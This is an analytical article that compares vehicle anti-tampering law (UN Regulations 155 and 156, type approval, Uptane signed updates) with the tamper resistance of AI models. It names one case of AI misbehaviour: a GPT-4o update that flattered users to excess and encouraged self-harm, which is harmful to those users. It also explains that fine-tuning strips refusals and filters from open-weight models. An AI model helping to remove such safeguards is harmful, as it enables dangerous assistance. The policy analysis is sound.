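# What vehicle cybersecurity regulation teaches about tamper-resistant AI models

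## What tampering means for cars and for AI models

Tampering means changing a product's software, data or hardware so that a protection stops working, against the intent of the maker or of the law. Car owners wind back odometers before a sale, remove exhaust filters and reprogram engines for more power, and governments and carmakers have spent decades trying to stop them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a related problem. They train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who obtains a copy can train it further until it no longer refuses. Almost nothing is tamper-proof, and engineers in both fields speak instead of tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to defeat a protection while keeping the product useful.

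The EU's Euro 7 emissions regulation defines tampering as switching off or modifying a vehicle's engine, pollution controls, battery, odometer or monitoring systems, including their software and data, with the result that the vehicle no longer complies. The definition doesn't require intent. This matters for AI too, because people sometimes remove a model's protections by accident.

### The computers inside a car

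A modern car can contain up to 100 electronic control units (ECUs), according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Safeguarding Automotive Electronics*. Each is a small computer that runs one or a few functions, such as the engine, the brakes or the dashboard display. A Wired report reproduced by Zeus News describes how the computers in the 2016 Tesla Model S were connected. The dashboard computer ran the web browser and the entertainment system. The units for steering, brakes and windshield wipers exchanged messages on a separate internal network, the CAN bus. A gateway computer between the dashboard computer and the CAN bus let only certain commands through.

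In September 2016, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent showed they could remotely apply the brakes of a moving Tesla Model S. They had replaced the gateway's software with their own, and the car didn't check where it came from. Tesla fixed the individual bugs and began requiring a digital signature on all software for the units on the internal network.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The carmaker computes a short fingerprint of the software file and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature, which is sent with the file. The car holds the matching public key, which it uses to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The public key can't be used to make new signatures. If someone alters the file, the fingerprint changes and the check fails. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), a voluntary guide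 from the US road safety agency, adds the condition that nobody has stolen the secret key.

A check at installation does not catch software that someone might write to the memory chip by another route. Secure boot repeats the check every time the unit starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite verifies the next program before running it, and that program verifies the one after. If a signature is bad, the unit does not start the software. This chain of checks has to begin in hardware, so many ECUs contain a hardware security module, a protected chip or part of a chip that stores keys and uses them without revealing them.

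Charlie Miller, one of two researchers who had taken over a Jeep a year before the Tesla demonstration, told Wired that signing might not have made their attack impossible, but "It would have been so much harder we probably wouldn't have bothered trying." Tencent's team kept trying, and in 2017 it found new vulnerabilities and again operated a Tesla's brakes remotely, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Model X “holiday show” easter egg hacked by Chinese research group*. Signing also burdens people other than attackers. Josh Corman, a founder of the security group I Am the Cavalry, told Wired that the large carmakers resisted it partly because their suppliers, dealers and independent mechanics also needed to change software.

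### Permission to sell a car

In the EU, Japan and India, a carmaker needs an authority's permission, called type approval, before it may sell a new model. Under the EU's framework law for vehicles, a national approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the administrative and technical requirements (current version in EUR-Lex, 2024). The authority examines the design rather than every car. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, certifying that the car matches the approved type (*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2018).

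The arrangement depends on production matching the design. An authority must be satisfied with the maker's production controls before it grants approval, and it must keep checking samples afterwards (Deka and Sarkar, *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026). EU checks once consisted mainly of tests on prototypes, but member states must now also spot-check vehicles already on the market, according to VDA, the German carmakers' association. Countries that apply the same UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement, so one approval can open many markets. Cybersecurity entered car law by this route, through UN Regulation 155, under which authorities audit a carmaker's security processes. The EU has required it for new vehicle types since July 2022 (Vehicle Certification Agency, *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, 2026).

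The United States has no type approval for vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) explains that manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. They must use "reasonable care" in doing so and risk a civil penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation. Since 1968, NHTSA has tested vehicles after they reach the market. Emissions are an exception. Deka and Sarkar point out that nobody may sell a new vehicle in the US without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency, which is effectively approval before sale.

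Type approval and self-certification both bind the manufacturer. Most of what an owner later does to the car falls under separate rules on registration, periodic inspection and the sale of parts.

### Models, weights and the places for a safeguard

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights. Training starts from roughly random weights and adjusts them in a very large number of small steps, each of which brings the model's output a little closer to the training examples. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on a finished model with new data, usually far less of it. A company might fine-tune a general model into a customer-service assistant, but someone else can use the same procedure to train away the model's refusals. The weights contain no equivalent of the Tesla's signature check, so a program that can run the original file can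 also run the altered one.

Developers release models in two main ways, hosted and open-weight. People reach a hosted model only through the provider's servers and never receive the weights, so the provider can update, restrict or withdraw it. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes an open-weight model as a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by roughly 6 to 12 months.

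A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help, and it can be in one of three places. The first is the weights, where the developer removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the model to refuse. The second is the software around the model, typically a filter that reads requests and answers and blocks some of them. The third is the provider's servers, where staff can check who a customer is, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace a model that turns out badly. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed.

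Publishing the weights therefore removes most of the protection. The model no longer has to run on the provider's servers, and Casper and colleagues describe the filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, and fine-tuning can undo those, sometimes even when it is harmless in intent and content. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the work burdensome. Experiments on training models to resist tampering are needed to show how burdensome. Hosted models can also be tampered with, since some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and researchers have used such services to break safeguards. But the provider can at least see the data and refuse the job.

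### Who tampers

Whether a protection works depends on who it has to stop. An outside attacker has no right to the car and usually works from a distance. In such an attack, the owner is the victim and wants the protection to hold.

The Jeep case is the best-known example. In 2015 Miller and his colleague Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. The wireless carrier quickly blocked traffic to the vulnerable entry point, as NHTSA notes, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million cars to update their software. A year later the two researchers plugged a laptop into the Cherokee's diagnostic port and could jerk the steering wheel while the car was moving. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reports that this Cherokee ran without the patch. According to Digital Trends, Fiat Chrysler said the car had received the patch and that someone had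 since put older software back. Either way, a block in the phone network has no effect on a cable, and a patch lasts only as long as the person holding the car leaves it in place. Miller and Valasek were researchers, but in 2016 they had the same access to the car as an owner would.

The same thing happens with a filter on an AI model. Suppose a company runs an open-weight model for its customers and puts a filter in front of it. The filter may well stop a customer who asks for help with a weapon, but it won't stop the company, which can switch it off.

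Car owners are also awkward adversaries because they often have a good reason to tamper. They hold the car lawfully and may only want to repair it. Under NHTSA's guidance, carmakers' security measures should not unduly restrict repairers the owner has chosen.

A business that sells car modifications has to find a method only once, and can then serve thousands of owners who could never have found it themselves. Many carmakers now encrypt the software in their engine computers, which makes tuning harder for independent firms, although The Drive reports that the firms can sometimes get past the encryption. Modified AI models spread in a similar way through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of versions there from which somebody has deliberately removed the safeguards, so a person who wants one doesn't need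 to know how to fine-tune a model.

The remaining adversary is the manufacturer. Signatures offer no protection here, because the manufacturer holds the key and its own cheating software would pass every check. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner in the official test than on the road, are the standard example, and the Euro 7 regulation has a separate term, "manipulation device", for a design that makes a car look compliant only under test. In June 2024 five Japanese manufacturers, including Toyota and Honda, acknowledged irregularities in their applications for approval. Deka and Sarkar collected thirteen failures of compliance paperwork that became public between 2012 and 2024, and found that the industry's routine verification had uncovered none of them. The sample is small and selected, and it leaves out any failures that routine checks caught before they became public, but it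 suggests that paperwork is a weak defence against the firm that writes it. An AI developer that tested one version of a model and released a weaker one would be in the same position as a manufacturer that cheats.

### One car and many copies

The largest difference between the two fields is that a car is a single physical object. In the US it carries a 17-character identification number that no other vehicle may share within 60 years. The owner registers it and, in many countries, has it inspected periodically. Someone who tampers with a car must either keep it off the road or drive it where police can see it. Authorities can also restrict the trade in parts. The Euro 7 regulation requires EU member states to prohibit, from 29 November 2026, the sale or fitting of parts that are meant for cars approved under the regulation but lack type approval under it themselves.

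Unlike a car, a weight file has no number plate to identify it. Anyone can make unlimited copies, which run on any computer with enough memory and processing power. This affects the cost of tampering as well as the chance of detection. Suppose it costs *D* to develop a modification and *c* to fit it to one car. Modifying *n* cars then costs *D* + *nc*, and the cost for each owner never falls below *c*. With a model, *c* is close to zero, because once one skilled person has paid *D*, everyone else can download the result. A safeguard that takes weeks to remove might discourage a car owner, but with a published model only one person has to spend those weeks.

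*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about export controls, which work reasonably well for goods that are physical and traceable. A model file is neither, but the computer that runs a large model is still both, and the paper suggests lighter export restrictions for chipmakers that build in certified safety features.

Selling a car falls somewhere between hosting a model, which hands over nothing, and publishing its weights, which hands over everything. A carmaker hands over the car but keeps the signing keys, and the state keeps a register of where the car is. The car cases are therefore useful for separating protections that work only because there is one registered car to find and inspect from those that would still work if anyone could copy the car for free.

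## UN Regulation 155: approving a carmaker's security

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, but it sets very few technical requirements for the car. An authority first assesses how the manufacturer manages security across the company, then checks how it applied those methods to one type of vehicle. The manufacturer chooses the protections and has to justify the choice.

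The current version, *UN Regulation No. 155* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one ECU. Oberti, Abrate and colleagues (2024) explain in *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* that the regulation took effect in January 2021 and excludes agricultural vehicles. The EU first applied the requirement to new vehicle types, then extended it two years later, on 7 July 2024, to types that already had approval. Makers of small series got two more years in each case, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority.

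### A certificate for the manufacturer

Before a manufacturer can apply for approval of a vehicle, it needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), the processes it uses to find security risks, decide what to do about them, test its vehicles and respond to attacks. These processes must cover each type of vehicle from development until the last one has left the road. The manufacturer submits a description of the system and a signed declaration. The authority, or a testing body acting for it (a technical service), then assesses them.

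The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check at any time whether the manufacturer still meets the requirements, and must withdraw the certificate if it doesn't.

The regulation has no pass mark, so each authority has to work out its own method of assessment. In 2022 an expert from China told the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles that the lack of a pass mark made it difficult to base a national standard on the regulation, according to *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents. Italy's transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili) set out its method in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022).

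Italian auditors give every item on a checklist 0, 1 or 2 points and calculate the average. A single zero means failure. Without zeros, the average is 1 plus the share of items with 2 points, so a manufacturer needs 2 points on at least 70% of the items to reach the passing average of 1.7. If the average is at least 1.4 but below 1.7, the manufacturer has to make corrections and go through one more audit. Below 1.4, it fails. All items count equally, so a 1 for testing lowers the average as much as a 1 for supplier contracts.

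Most of the items concern how the company works. The auditors should mark a requirement as unmet if, for instance, staff routinely bypass the security processes to achieve business goals, or if the company assumes it is secure because nothing has gone wrong. A team of two or three people spends up to five days on site, where it can see documents that the manufacturer won't send out. The procedure takes at most 21 days if no step has to be repeated, and the authority audits the company again at least once a year.

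An audit like this should catch a manufacturer that has no security staff or ignores its own rules. It is less likely to catch a weak but well-documented design, so the authority also has to examine the vehicle.

### Approving a type of vehicle

For each new vehicle type, the manufacturer identifies the critical parts and carries out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover how the parts interact with one another and with outside systems such as the company's servers, as well as every threat in Annex 5 of the regulation. The annex lists 30 broad kinds of threat with examples and matches them to protective measures called mitigations. The manufacturer then fits "proportionate" mitigations and tests whether they work.

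The authority checks the documents and must also test a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, to confirm that it has the documented protections. The authority tests a sample, concentrating on the risks that the risk assessment rates as high. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the manufacturer rates the risks. If the manufacturer underestimates one, the authority is less likely to test it, although the regulation still allows that test.

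In Italy, the technical service chooses some of the tests that the manufacturer or a laboratory has already run and has them repeated under its supervision, normally with help from outside experts. It has up to two days for this. Repeating a test can expose a false or careless result, but it won't reveal an attack that nobody thought to try.

The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer:

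- did not carry out the exhaustive risk assessment, or left out threats from Annex 5;
- did not protect the vehicle against the risks it had identified;
- did not secure any area of the vehicle's systems that is set aside for aftermarket software;
- did not test its protections sufficiently before approval;
- gave the authority too little information to judge.

A successful break-in during testing is not a separate ground for refusing approval. To refuse because of one, an authority would have to argue that it is evidence the manufacturer had not protected the vehicle against a known risk.

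The regulation eased its requirements for older designs, because many vehicles were already in development before any manufacturer had a certified CSMS. For types first approved before 1 July 2024, a manufacturer that could show it had been impossible to develop the vehicle under the certified system only had to demonstrate that it had "adequately considered" cybersecurity during development. It could also replace an Annex 5 mitigation that was technically impossible. The Italian ministry points out that this relief covers only the development phase, and that production and monitoring must comply in full.

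The relief also applies to later extensions of the same approval, so a car built in 2026 may still have an approval on the easier terms. The cut-off date for motorcycles and other light vehicles is 1 July 2029.

### An example: falsified mileage

Annex 5 includes several threats that might come from an owner as well as an outside attacker. One of them, threat 20.4, is manipulating driving data such as mileage or speed. The corresponding mitigation, M7, is that "access control techniques and designs shall be applied to protect system data/code". For examples, the annex refers manufacturers to OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. It adds that comparing data from different sources could help against manipulated sensors or transmissions.

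Suppose a carmaker applies this to its odometer. It first estimates how likely someone is to change the stored mileage and how much harm that would do, then chooses a design. It might require a secret key for any command that changes the value, keep a second copy in another ECU, or store the figure in a hardware security module. Any of these could count as access control, though some are much harder to defeat than others. M7 doesn't specify how many hours of work or how much equipment the protection must withstand, or whether it must stop someone who removes the chip.

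The manufacturer therefore decides how strong the protection should be, and the authority decides whether to accept its reasons. Under the Italian guidance on what "proportionate" means, a manufacturer may argue that a negligible risk needs no mitigation, and it may use a measure that isn't in Annex 5 if it can show that the measure suits the risk. This lets manufacturers adopt better technology without waiting for the UN to amend the annex. It also means that two approved cars can differ greatly in how well they resist the same tampering, and a buyer can't tell this from the approval mark.

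The risk estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. If an owner winds back an odometer, the next buyer bears most of the cost and the carmaker very little. The regulation defines risk as possible harm to "the organization or to an individual", which is broad enough to include that buyer. But the manufacturer estimates the risk, so an authority that wants stronger odometer protection has to persuade the manufacturer that its estimate is too low.

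### Monitoring, reports and withdrawal

A CSMS must include continual monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including in vehicles after their first registration. The manufacturer must be able to detect attacks from the vehicles' own data and logs, while respecting the privacy rights of owners and drivers. Each type of vehicle also needs a way to support an investigation after an attack. According to the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili, this could be a log that keeps the most recent events and overwrites the oldest. The monitoring doesn't have to happen inside the car, because a manufacturer can also monitor its servers or the mobile network.

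A manufacturer that finds a threat needing a response must deal with it within a "reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define in days. Under the Italian guidance, the manufacturer needs a process that sorts problems by seriousness and sets a deadline for each class, and it must be able to explain those deadlines. The authority can object to a deadline.

At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including any new attacks, to the authority or technical service and confirm that its mitigations still work. The authority verifies the report and can require the manufacturer to fix a protection that has stopped working. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate, which can lead to the loss of the approvals that depend on it. The authority may also withdraw a vehicle's approval directly if the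 manufacturer breaks the rules or if sample vehicles fail to comply.

The threat of withdrawing approval is strongest while a vehicle model is selling well. A manufacturer has less to lose once production has ended, and in May 2026 Germany asked the UN working party what legal basis manufacturers' duties had after that.

Against tampering by owners, the monitoring duty is probably more useful than the approval. An authority checks the odometer's protection once, before sale, whereas tuning firms and mileage fraudsters can look for ways around it for as long as the model is on the road. A manufacturer that monitors for new methods can respond to them, but it depends on data from a car whose owner may want to cut it off.

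### How authorities check one another

Because of mutual recognition, a lenient authority in one country would affect all the others. To help prevent this, the regulation requires authorities to share their assessment methods through DETA, a secure online database that the UN Economic Commission for Europe set up for approval documents. An authority must upload its methods at least 14 days before it grants its first approval, in enough detail to show the minimum performance it accepts. The other authorities have 14 days to comment. If the authorities can't settle a disagreement, the UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that they must all follow.

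After each approval, the authority has 14 days to upload the approval and its documentation to a database. Other countries in the system may study them and raise a dispute. Countries outside the system can't, and China complained in 2022 that it had no access to the database.

In 2020, Russia noticed that the text doesn't specify whether an authority may go ahead with an approval while comments on its methods are still unresolved. Russia proposed that the authority should wait, but Japan, France, Italy and the UK preferred to leave the text unchanged, and Russia withdrew the proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2020).

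To guard against manufacturers that shop around, Italy also requires an applicant to declare that it has not applied for the same approval in another country and that no authority has refused or withdrawn approval for that type.

Another dispute concerns manufacturers that use two authorities. UN guidance from 2023, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), allows one authority to recognise a CSMS certificate from another. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority had issued the certificate and another had approved the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this had created problems with assessment and enforcement. The regulation requires yearly reports to "the Approval Authority" but doesn't specify which one if there are two, so each could assume that the other was watching the manufacturer.

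In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that an authority should refuse approval unless it had issued the manufacturer's certificate itself. They proposed the same rule for certificates under UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026), they wanted to make the assessment more complete and reporting duties clearer.

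GlobalAutoRegs also attributes objections from April 2026 to the UK. The objectors argued that because a CSMS covers an entire company, the rule would have huge consequences for manufacturers that deal with several authorities. They added that ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the general standards for quality and environmental management, have no such rule. They wanted authorities to remain free to accept one another's certificates and to exchange more information when they did. The attribution may be a mistake. The UK backed the opposite position less than two weeks later, and associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted nearly identical objections in May, as GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits* shows.

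The industry associations still opposed the rule in September. They argued that several authorities would have to certify the same management system, and that the legal consequences of challenging one of the certificates were unknown. The working party nevertheless adopted an amended version and sent it on for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026).

The associations are right that duplicate audits would be wasteful, but the German case suggests that splitting the work also has a drawback. Exchanging information would help only if the two authorities agreed on which of them had to act. To make audits more uniform, the countries in the 1958 agreement voted 35 to 0 in March 2026 to require that any technical service auditing management systems meet an international standard for auditors, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025).

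### Suppliers and operators

Only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under Regulation 155, although other companies make many of the ECUs and much of the software. The manufacturer must show that it manages the risks from these suppliers, which it usually does through contracts. According to the Italian guidance, managing these risks becomes difficult beyond the supplier's own suppliers.

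Oberti and colleagues describe a practical problem with leaving everything to the manufacturer. When someone finds a vulnerability in a part, the companies involved need to work out how serious it is, but often nobody has disclosed the vehicle's full architecture, and companies don't share their risk assessments consistently. Some suppliers would like their own certificates, and in April 2026 the UK presented a plan for approving components separately.

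The UK pointed out a different gap at the same meeting. New rules for automated vehicles allow a company to run a service with cars bought from a manufacturer, and to switch off the automated driving remotely. An attacker who broke into that company's computers might be able to send commands to its cars. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers, but it has no equivalent provision for customers, such as the operator of this kind of service. The UK suggested that manufacturers identify the risks operators create and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

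That would be an improvement, but the approval would still bind only the manufacturer. A carmaker can refuse to buy from a careless supplier, but it has less power over an operator that already owns the cars.

AI developers face this problem with downstream developers, the people and companies that modify models built by others. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who they are. A rule modelled on the supplier provisions of Regulation 155 would cover the firms that provide a developer's training data and servers, but not the people most likely to remove the safeguards.

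### Evidence of the effect

It is hard to tell from public information whether the regulation has made cars more difficult to attack or tamper with. An authority that refuses or withdraws an approval must notify the other countries that apply the regulation, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the public. No refusal or withdrawal is widely known. This might mean that manufacturers comply, that authorities are lenient, or that manufacturers correct their applications before an authority formally refuses them. The manufacturers' yearly reports to the authorities would help distinguish these explanations, but manufacturers don't have to publish them.

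Counting the flaws that researchers find in new cars doesn't show whether the regulation works either. A flaw in an approved car shows that approval doesn't guarantee security, but the regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks and respond to new ones, not to eliminate them. Measuring its effect would require a comparison group to estimate how many flaws the same cars would have had without it.

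A good comparison group is hard to find. Cars from before 2022 have fewer internet connections, so attackers have fewer ways in, and security researchers may prefer to study the latest models. Cars sold in the US are not subject to the regulation, but many manufacturers also sell in markets where it applies and have little reason to maintain two versions of their security software. If the regulation improved those manufacturers' cars, it would have improved the ones sold in the US too, so comparing the two markets would underestimate its effect.

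The end of the relief in July 2024 offers a somewhat better test. A researcher could compare vehicle types first approved shortly before that date with types first approved shortly after it, and follow both groups for several years. But manufacturers could choose when to apply, and those with the weakest designs had the most reason to apply before the relief ended. The researcher would also need to know which types had used the relief, and manufacturers don't have to disclose this publicly.

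The most useful figures on owner tampering would be the share of cars that have been modified and the price of each type of modification. If the price of a given modification rose sharply for cars approved under the full rules, that would be reasonable evidence that the protections had become harder to defeat. The regulation might not be the cause, though, because carmakers also have commercial reasons to protect their software.

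### The EU's code of practice for AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Like Regulation 155, the code's safety and security chapter mainly concerns the developer's process. Developers that sign must write a framework for how they will identify risks, decide which are acceptable, test their models and respond to incidents. They must then apply the framework to each model and describe the results in a report.

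The AI Office, part of the Commission, receives the framework and the reports. The developer must normally deliver a model's report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. This is the main difference from cars, where the carmaker must satisfy the authority before the first sale. The code does require independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

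The code sets stricter deadlines than Regulation 155. A developer must submit a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, whereas a carmaker must report yearly and act within a "reasonable timeframe". Fixed deadlines are easier to enforce because the AI Office doesn't first have to argue about what is reasonable.

The code also covers open-weight models if they are capable enough. It requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attacks, including fine-tuning, and the developer must take into account how it plans to release the model. So in principle, a developer that plans to publish the weights needs to build stronger safeguards into them than one that keeps the model on its own servers. But the code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning a safeguard has to survive, so "sufficiently robust" leaves much the same discretion as "proportionate" does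 for odometers.

The developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends once it has published them. The Commission can still order the developer to withdraw the model from the market, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. An approval authority can at least stop a factory from putting more cars on the road by withdrawing the car's approval. Any useful check of an open-weight model's safeguards therefore has to come before release, and the code leaves most of that check to the developer and evaluators the developer chooses.

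## Signed software updates in cars and signed AI models

An authority approves a car's design before sale, but the manufacturer can later change the car's software over the mobile network. UN Regulation 156 covers these changes. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), and applies to cars, buses, lorries, trailers and agricultural vehicles that permit software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates against tampering and check whether an updated car still matches its approval.

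### Checking an update against the approval

Approval works much as it does under Regulation 155, but the three-year certificate covers the manufacturer's software update management system (SUMS), the processes it uses to assess, secure and record updates.

*UN Regulation No. 156* (Glama's copy of the original text) requires the manufacturer to identify which vehicles should receive each update and check that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects any type-approved system. For example, the old test results may no longer cover the car, or the update may add a function that the car lacked when the authority approved it.

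Suppose a manufacturer updates the power steering ECU. If the update only corrects the wording of a fault message, the steering approval probably still holds. If it changes how much the motor helps the driver, the old steering tests may no longer apply. The manufacturer may then have to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

The manufacturer makes this assessment itself. It must record the purpose of every update, the systems affected and whether it asked for approval, and the authority can ask to see the records. If the manufacturer wrongly decides that an update doesn't matter, the records will contain evidence of the mistake, but the update will already be in the cars by the time the authority checks.

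The regulation requires the manufacturer to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent" their compromise. Digital signatures are the usual way to do this, though the regulation doesn't name them. For updates over the air, the car must have enough power to finish the installation and be able to return to its previous software or a safe state if the installation fails. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user beforehand what the update will change, but the regulation doesn't give the user a right to refuse it.

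In the EU, every new vehicle type has needed approval under Regulation 156 since July 2024, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. Since July 2026 the requirement has also applied to new vehicles of older types if the manufacturer sends updates that affect approved features after registration. Vehicles that one company starts and another finishes, such as a van with a special body, have until July 2029.

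### A number for the approved software

A car contains many pieces of software, and the approval mark doesn't show which versions the approval covers. Regulation 156 therefore introduced an identification number, the RxSWIN. The x stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each RxSWIN and data for checking each file, such as a hash, a kind of fingerprint used in digital signatures. An inspector can read the RxSWIN through the car's diagnostic port.

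The RxSWIN changes only when the manufacturer modifies the software in a way that leads to an extended or new approval. In the steering example, the corrected fault message would not change RX79SWIN, but the new motor software probably would. The manufacturer would update the register in both cases.

The system helps an honest manufacturer and its authority keep track of versions. It does less against tampering, because the manufacturer assigns the RxSWIN as a label and the car doesn't calculate it from the software it is running. If an owner alters the steering software but leaves the label alone, an inspector who reads only the label won't detect the change.

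The manufacturer must protect the label against unauthorised changes and have a process for checking that a component's software matches the register. Comparing hashes could expose the altered steering software, but only if the inspector can trust the hash the car reports, since altered software could report the old hash.

### The 2025 amendments and what remained unsolved

In November 2025 the countries in the 1958 agreement voted 42 to 0 for a revised version of the regulation, the 01 series of amendments (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R156*). Such changes take effect unless a blocking minority of countries objects within six months (European Commission, 2025).

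The amendments mainly concern the RxSWIN. Under the original text, a manufacturer could leave RxSWINs out of the car if it declared the software versions to the authority and kept the declaration current. A document on the new version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives a stricter interpretation. Under it, a manufacturer that updates cars already on the road needs an RxSWIN for every regulation whose approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for the system concerned. Manufacturers may have to change their SUMS to comply, so the certificate must now show which version of the regulation it covers.

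This works only if the other UN regulations also refer to the RxSWIN. In a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) showed the intended division, in which Regulation 156 contains the requirements for updates and each technical regulation defines its own RxSWIN. Countries were still working on those definitions in 2026. A proposal from May of that year would add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 regulations, including those on brakes and steering (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

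OICA, the international association of carmakers, had already questioned in February whether adding them to every regulation was worthwhile. It warned of circular references between those regulations and Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The UN working party was still discussing the amendments in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

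The May proposal would also make clear that a manufacturer can extend the approval of a car it no longer builds, which it must do to send an update that affects that approval. The proposal would let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered.

Officials still needed a numbering system that shows how updates have changed an approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* (2026). They were also discussing how the rules should apply when several companies build one vehicle in stages.

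### Uptane: two sources that must agree

Regulation 156 leaves the technical design of the update system to the manufacturer. One published design is Uptane, which Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues (2016) developed with advice from the US car industry. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, who used mathematical methods to check its security properties, say it is widely considered the next de facto standard for over-the-air car updates.

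Uptane's designers started by asking where to keep the signing key. A carmaker may want to send each car a different set of files, depending on its parts and the features its owner has bought. A server can do this automatically if it holds a signing key, but an intruder who takes over the server can sign anything. A key on a device with no internet connection is much safer, but a person has to fetch it for every signature. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced carmakers to choose between customised updates and resistance to a break-in.

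Uptane uses two repositories, each with its own keys. The image repository holds the software files (images) and signed descriptions of them. People manage this repository and can keep its most sensitive keys offline. The director repository runs automatically and selects the images each car should install. The car's main ECU accepts an image only if the descriptions from both repositories match. An intruder who takes over the director can send a car the wrong image from the image repository, but can't make the main ECU accept an image the intruder created.

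Within each repository, four roles divide up the signing:

- The targets role signs the descriptions of images, including their size and hash.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of those descriptions, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a statement of which snapshot is the latest.
- The root role signs the list of public keys for all four roles and can replace a stolen key.

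A carmaker can require several signatures for a role. Suppose a role has three keys and needs signatures from any two. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single key. Keeping all three keys in the same safe would remove most of this advantage, because one burglar could take them all.

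Every signed statement also has an expiry date and a version number. The expiry date limits how long an attacker can keep presenting an old statement as the latest. The ECU stores the last version number it accepted and rejects anything lower, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling old software with a known flaw.

### An update from the supplier to the brakes

The Uptane standard gives the example of a supplier that has revised the software for a brake ECU. The update would reach a car as follows:

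1. The supplier signs a description of the image. The carmaker has authorised the supplier's key for this ECU's software, so the key is no use for signing images for the engine. The carmaker adds the image and its description to the image repository.
2. The car's main ECU sends the director a signed report of the software that each ECU is running. The director looks up the car in its database, works out what it needs and signs an instruction that names the brake ECU's serial number and the image.
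3. The main ECU checks the director's statements. It looks for enough valid signatures, an expiry date in the future and a version number no lower than the last.
4. It makes the same checks on the image repository's statements and compares the two descriptions of the brake image. If they differ, it rejects the update.
5. The main ECU downloads the image, recalculates the hash and passes the image to the brake ECU. The brake ECU makes its own checks, including whether the image is meant for its hardware.
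6. The brake ECU installs the image when the car is in a safe condition, such as parked, and reports what it is now running.

Some ECUs are too weak to make all the checks in steps 3 and 4. They may do a partial check, which covers only the director's description of the image, and rely on the main ECU to have compared the two repositories.

The table shows what various attackers could still do. It combines the current standard with the analysis by Kuppusamy and colleagues, whose basic design had a single repository with a director role.

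| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What the attacker still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The network connection | Block or delay updates | Alter an update, or pass off an expired statement as current |
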